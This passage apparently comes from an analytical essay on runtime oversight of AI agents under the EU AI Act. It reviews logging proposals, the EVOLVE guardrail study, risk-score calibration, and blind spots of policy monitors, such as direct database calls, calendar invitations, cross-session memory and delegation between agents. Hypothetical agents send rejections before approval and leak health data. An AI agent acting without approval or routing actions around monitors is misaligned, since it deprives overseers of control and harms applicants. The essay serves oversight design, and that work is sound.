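In *Article 14 at runtime*, Sirkkavaara (2026) argues that companies need evidence of human oversight for every consequential action an agent takes. An agent may pass every test before release and still cause harm through a series of innocent-looking calls. Sirkkavaara therefore wants the system to record whether each action was permitted, denied or sent to a person, along with the reason and a risk estimate with its margin of error. Any later tampering with the log should be detectable. The post is a contributor's view, published on Futurium, the European Commission's discussion platform. Sirkkavaara also recommends Vaara, an open-source tool that produces such records.

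For the recruitment agent, such records would show that the 200 rejections left the company before the recruiter approved the shortlist.

The argument overstates what the law requires. Neither Article 12 nor Article 14 expressly requires a separate oversight decision for every action. Sirkkavaara also applies Article 14 to deployers instead of providers, and expects outside assessment bodies to ask for the evidence, although no such body assesses a recruitment agent. The post is more careful in distinguishing evidence of compliance from a verdict that the system complies.

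A commenter, Remy Wehrung, objects that the more basic question is why anyone gave the agent those permissions together. Wehrung adds that an oversight tool can be as opaque as the model it monitors, and that checking everything could turn into a "Turing police". Sirkkavaara replies that banks score every transaction but pass only a few to people, and that nobody can test a company's reasons for granting permissions without seeing how the agent used those permissions.

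Both are right, but Wehrung's question should come first. If the agent doesn't need free-text email, the employer can remove that permission and has no emails to score. Detailed records are most useful for the permissions that remain.

People should not have to review more actions just because more are recorded. Kaptein and colleagues say that sending every action to a reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose. It is doubtful that this would satisfy even the letter, because the article requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively".

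### Safety checks that change over time

A rule written for scores and shortlists may not cover the risks of a new tool. In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested EVOLVE, a system that writes new checks as it encounters new risks. A language model examines a request and the agent's planned actions, then writes a small program to test for the danger it finds. EVOLVE merges this check with a similar existing one, runs it in isolation and audits the code. It tries to repair a faulty check up to three times before discarding it.

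Yang and colleagues tested EVOLVE on three collections of safe and unsafe agent tasks with four language models. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe cases a system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. EVOLVE scored between 0.86 and 0.92 throughout. A rival system that relies on a specially trained model scored 0.83 on one collection and 0.18 on another.

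The new checks were often faulty. With two of the models, more than 20% of the checks had security weaknesses when first written. Auditing and repair reduced the share from 44.8% to 8.2% for programming tasks with DeepSeek, and from 15.9% to 1.9% for financial tasks with GPT-4o. These figures depend on a language model's judgement of what counts as a weakness. The audit also looked for ten common types of software flaw, so a secure program that failed to detect unfair rejections could pass.

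Another test froze the collection of checks and used it on 252 cases. GPT-4o judged 78.2% of them correctly with the checks and 62.7% without. It caught about 98% of unsafe cases either way, so the gain came from fewer false alarms, which would help an overloaded reviewer. But EVOLVE had built the checks while working through the same 252 cases, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would work on new ones.

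None of these experiments gave an agent a new tool partway through a task and measured whether the checks still worked. The experiments support using a model to propose checks. But a new check also changes the oversight path, so an employer should send any check that holds fewer actions through the admission gate.

### Uncalibrated risk scores

A score of 0.7 is calibrated if about 70% of the actions that receive it are violations. Kaptein and colleagues call calibration the central open problem, because it requires many recorded runs in which somebody has marked the violations. Kyvvu's engine currently treats its scores as measures of seriousness, so an organisation can't add them up to get an expected number of violations.

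The error could be large. Suppose an employer has 200 vacancies open and the engine gives each task a final score of 0.0005. The scores add up to 0.1, the budget from the earlier example. If the true chance of a violation is 1% per task, the employer should expect two violations, twenty times the budget, while the engine's total would still be within it. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 0.0005, someone would have to check nearly 6,000 tasks and find no violations.

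Sirkkavaara's margins of error would help show when a score is little more than a guess. An estimate of 0.4 with a range from 0.15 to 0.85 should lead to more caution than one with a range from 0.35 to 0.45. But the range also has to come from past results, which provide little evidence about a tool the agent gained yesterday, so the estimates are least reliable just after a change.

Errico also suggests measuring how far the agent's action is in meaning from the user's request. This could catch an agent that was asked to prepare for a meeting and ended up reading confidential strategy documents. It would probably miss the rejections, because an email telling applicants the outcome is close in meaning to an instruction to keep them informed.

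Kaptein and colleagues expect the large majority of useful rules to be yes-or-no conditions that need no probabilities, such as whether a certain approval has taken place. An employer can use those rules without a risk budget. It would lose a way of comparing risks across all its agents, but it would avoid relying on unchecked figures.

### Actions outside the monitored channel

A policy engine can stop only the actions that pass through it. Errico compares several places to put one. A gateway between the agent and its tool servers can inspect each call and its inputs, but it misses direct database connections and operating system commands. Code inside the agent's software has access to much more, including the user's original request, but a bug or malicious code could bypass it. A monitor in the operating system is the hardest to bypass, but it detects a network connection without distinguishing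 a rejection from an acknowledgement. If the agent runs on a vendor's computers, the employer depends on whatever controls the vendor provides.

Combining these helps, and so does keeping passwords away from the agent, as Bindschaedler and colleagues propose. If only the adapter can log in to the mail server, code written by the agent cannot send mail through it. The employer still has to find every other way the agent could send messages out, such as calendar invitations.

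Errico's engine tracks what an agent has read within one session, so it can miss personal data that the agent saved to memory in an earlier one. If the agent saves a note about an applicant on Monday and uses it to write an email on Tuesday, Tuesday's path may not show that the agent read the application. The engine should label the note as personal data when the agent retrieves it, or treat it as highly sensitive because it has no label.

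Path rules are also poor at catching the effect of the shortlist memory, because no single run shows that scores for people with career breaks have fallen over a year.

### Several agents acting together

Suppose one agent screens applications and asks another to arrange interviews. The screening agent passes on a summary of a candidate's health needs, and the scheduling agent emails it to an outside interviewer. A rule applied only to the scheduling agent's own sequence of actions would not flag the email, because that agent never opened an application.

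The shared state Σ is meant for such cases. The engine can record that the summary contains personal data and apply that record to whichever agent uses the summary next. Kaptein and colleagues have not settled how much information one agent's path should add to another's. Kyvvu's shared record takes a moment to update, so the engine may miss a violation when agents act at almost the same time.

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proposes that if any agent in a delegation chain needs approval for an action, the whole chain needs it, so an agent cannot avoid the requirement by delegating the action to another. The paper proves that its procedure has this property, but the proof covers only calls that go through the procedure. The rule also does not help if every agent may act without approval and the harm comes from combining their results.

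### Logs that hold sensitive data

A log detailed enough to show why the engine stopped an email will contain the email and perhaps parts of the application behind it, so it gathers in one place the data that the rules are supposed to protect. It also records how quickly each recruiter answers and how often they refuse, which an employer could use to judge staff as well as the agent.

Kaptein and colleagues suggest two levels of storage. Auditors could see the actions, scores and decisions, while the full texts would be available only for investigations and subject to stricter retention rules. This also eases the conflict between deleting data and keeping tamper-evident logs, in which deleting an entry breaks the chain. The employer can store the texts elsewhere and put only their hashes in the chain, so that it can delete an applicant's data without breaking the chain. But an auditor could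 then no longer recalculate a decision that depended on the deleted text.
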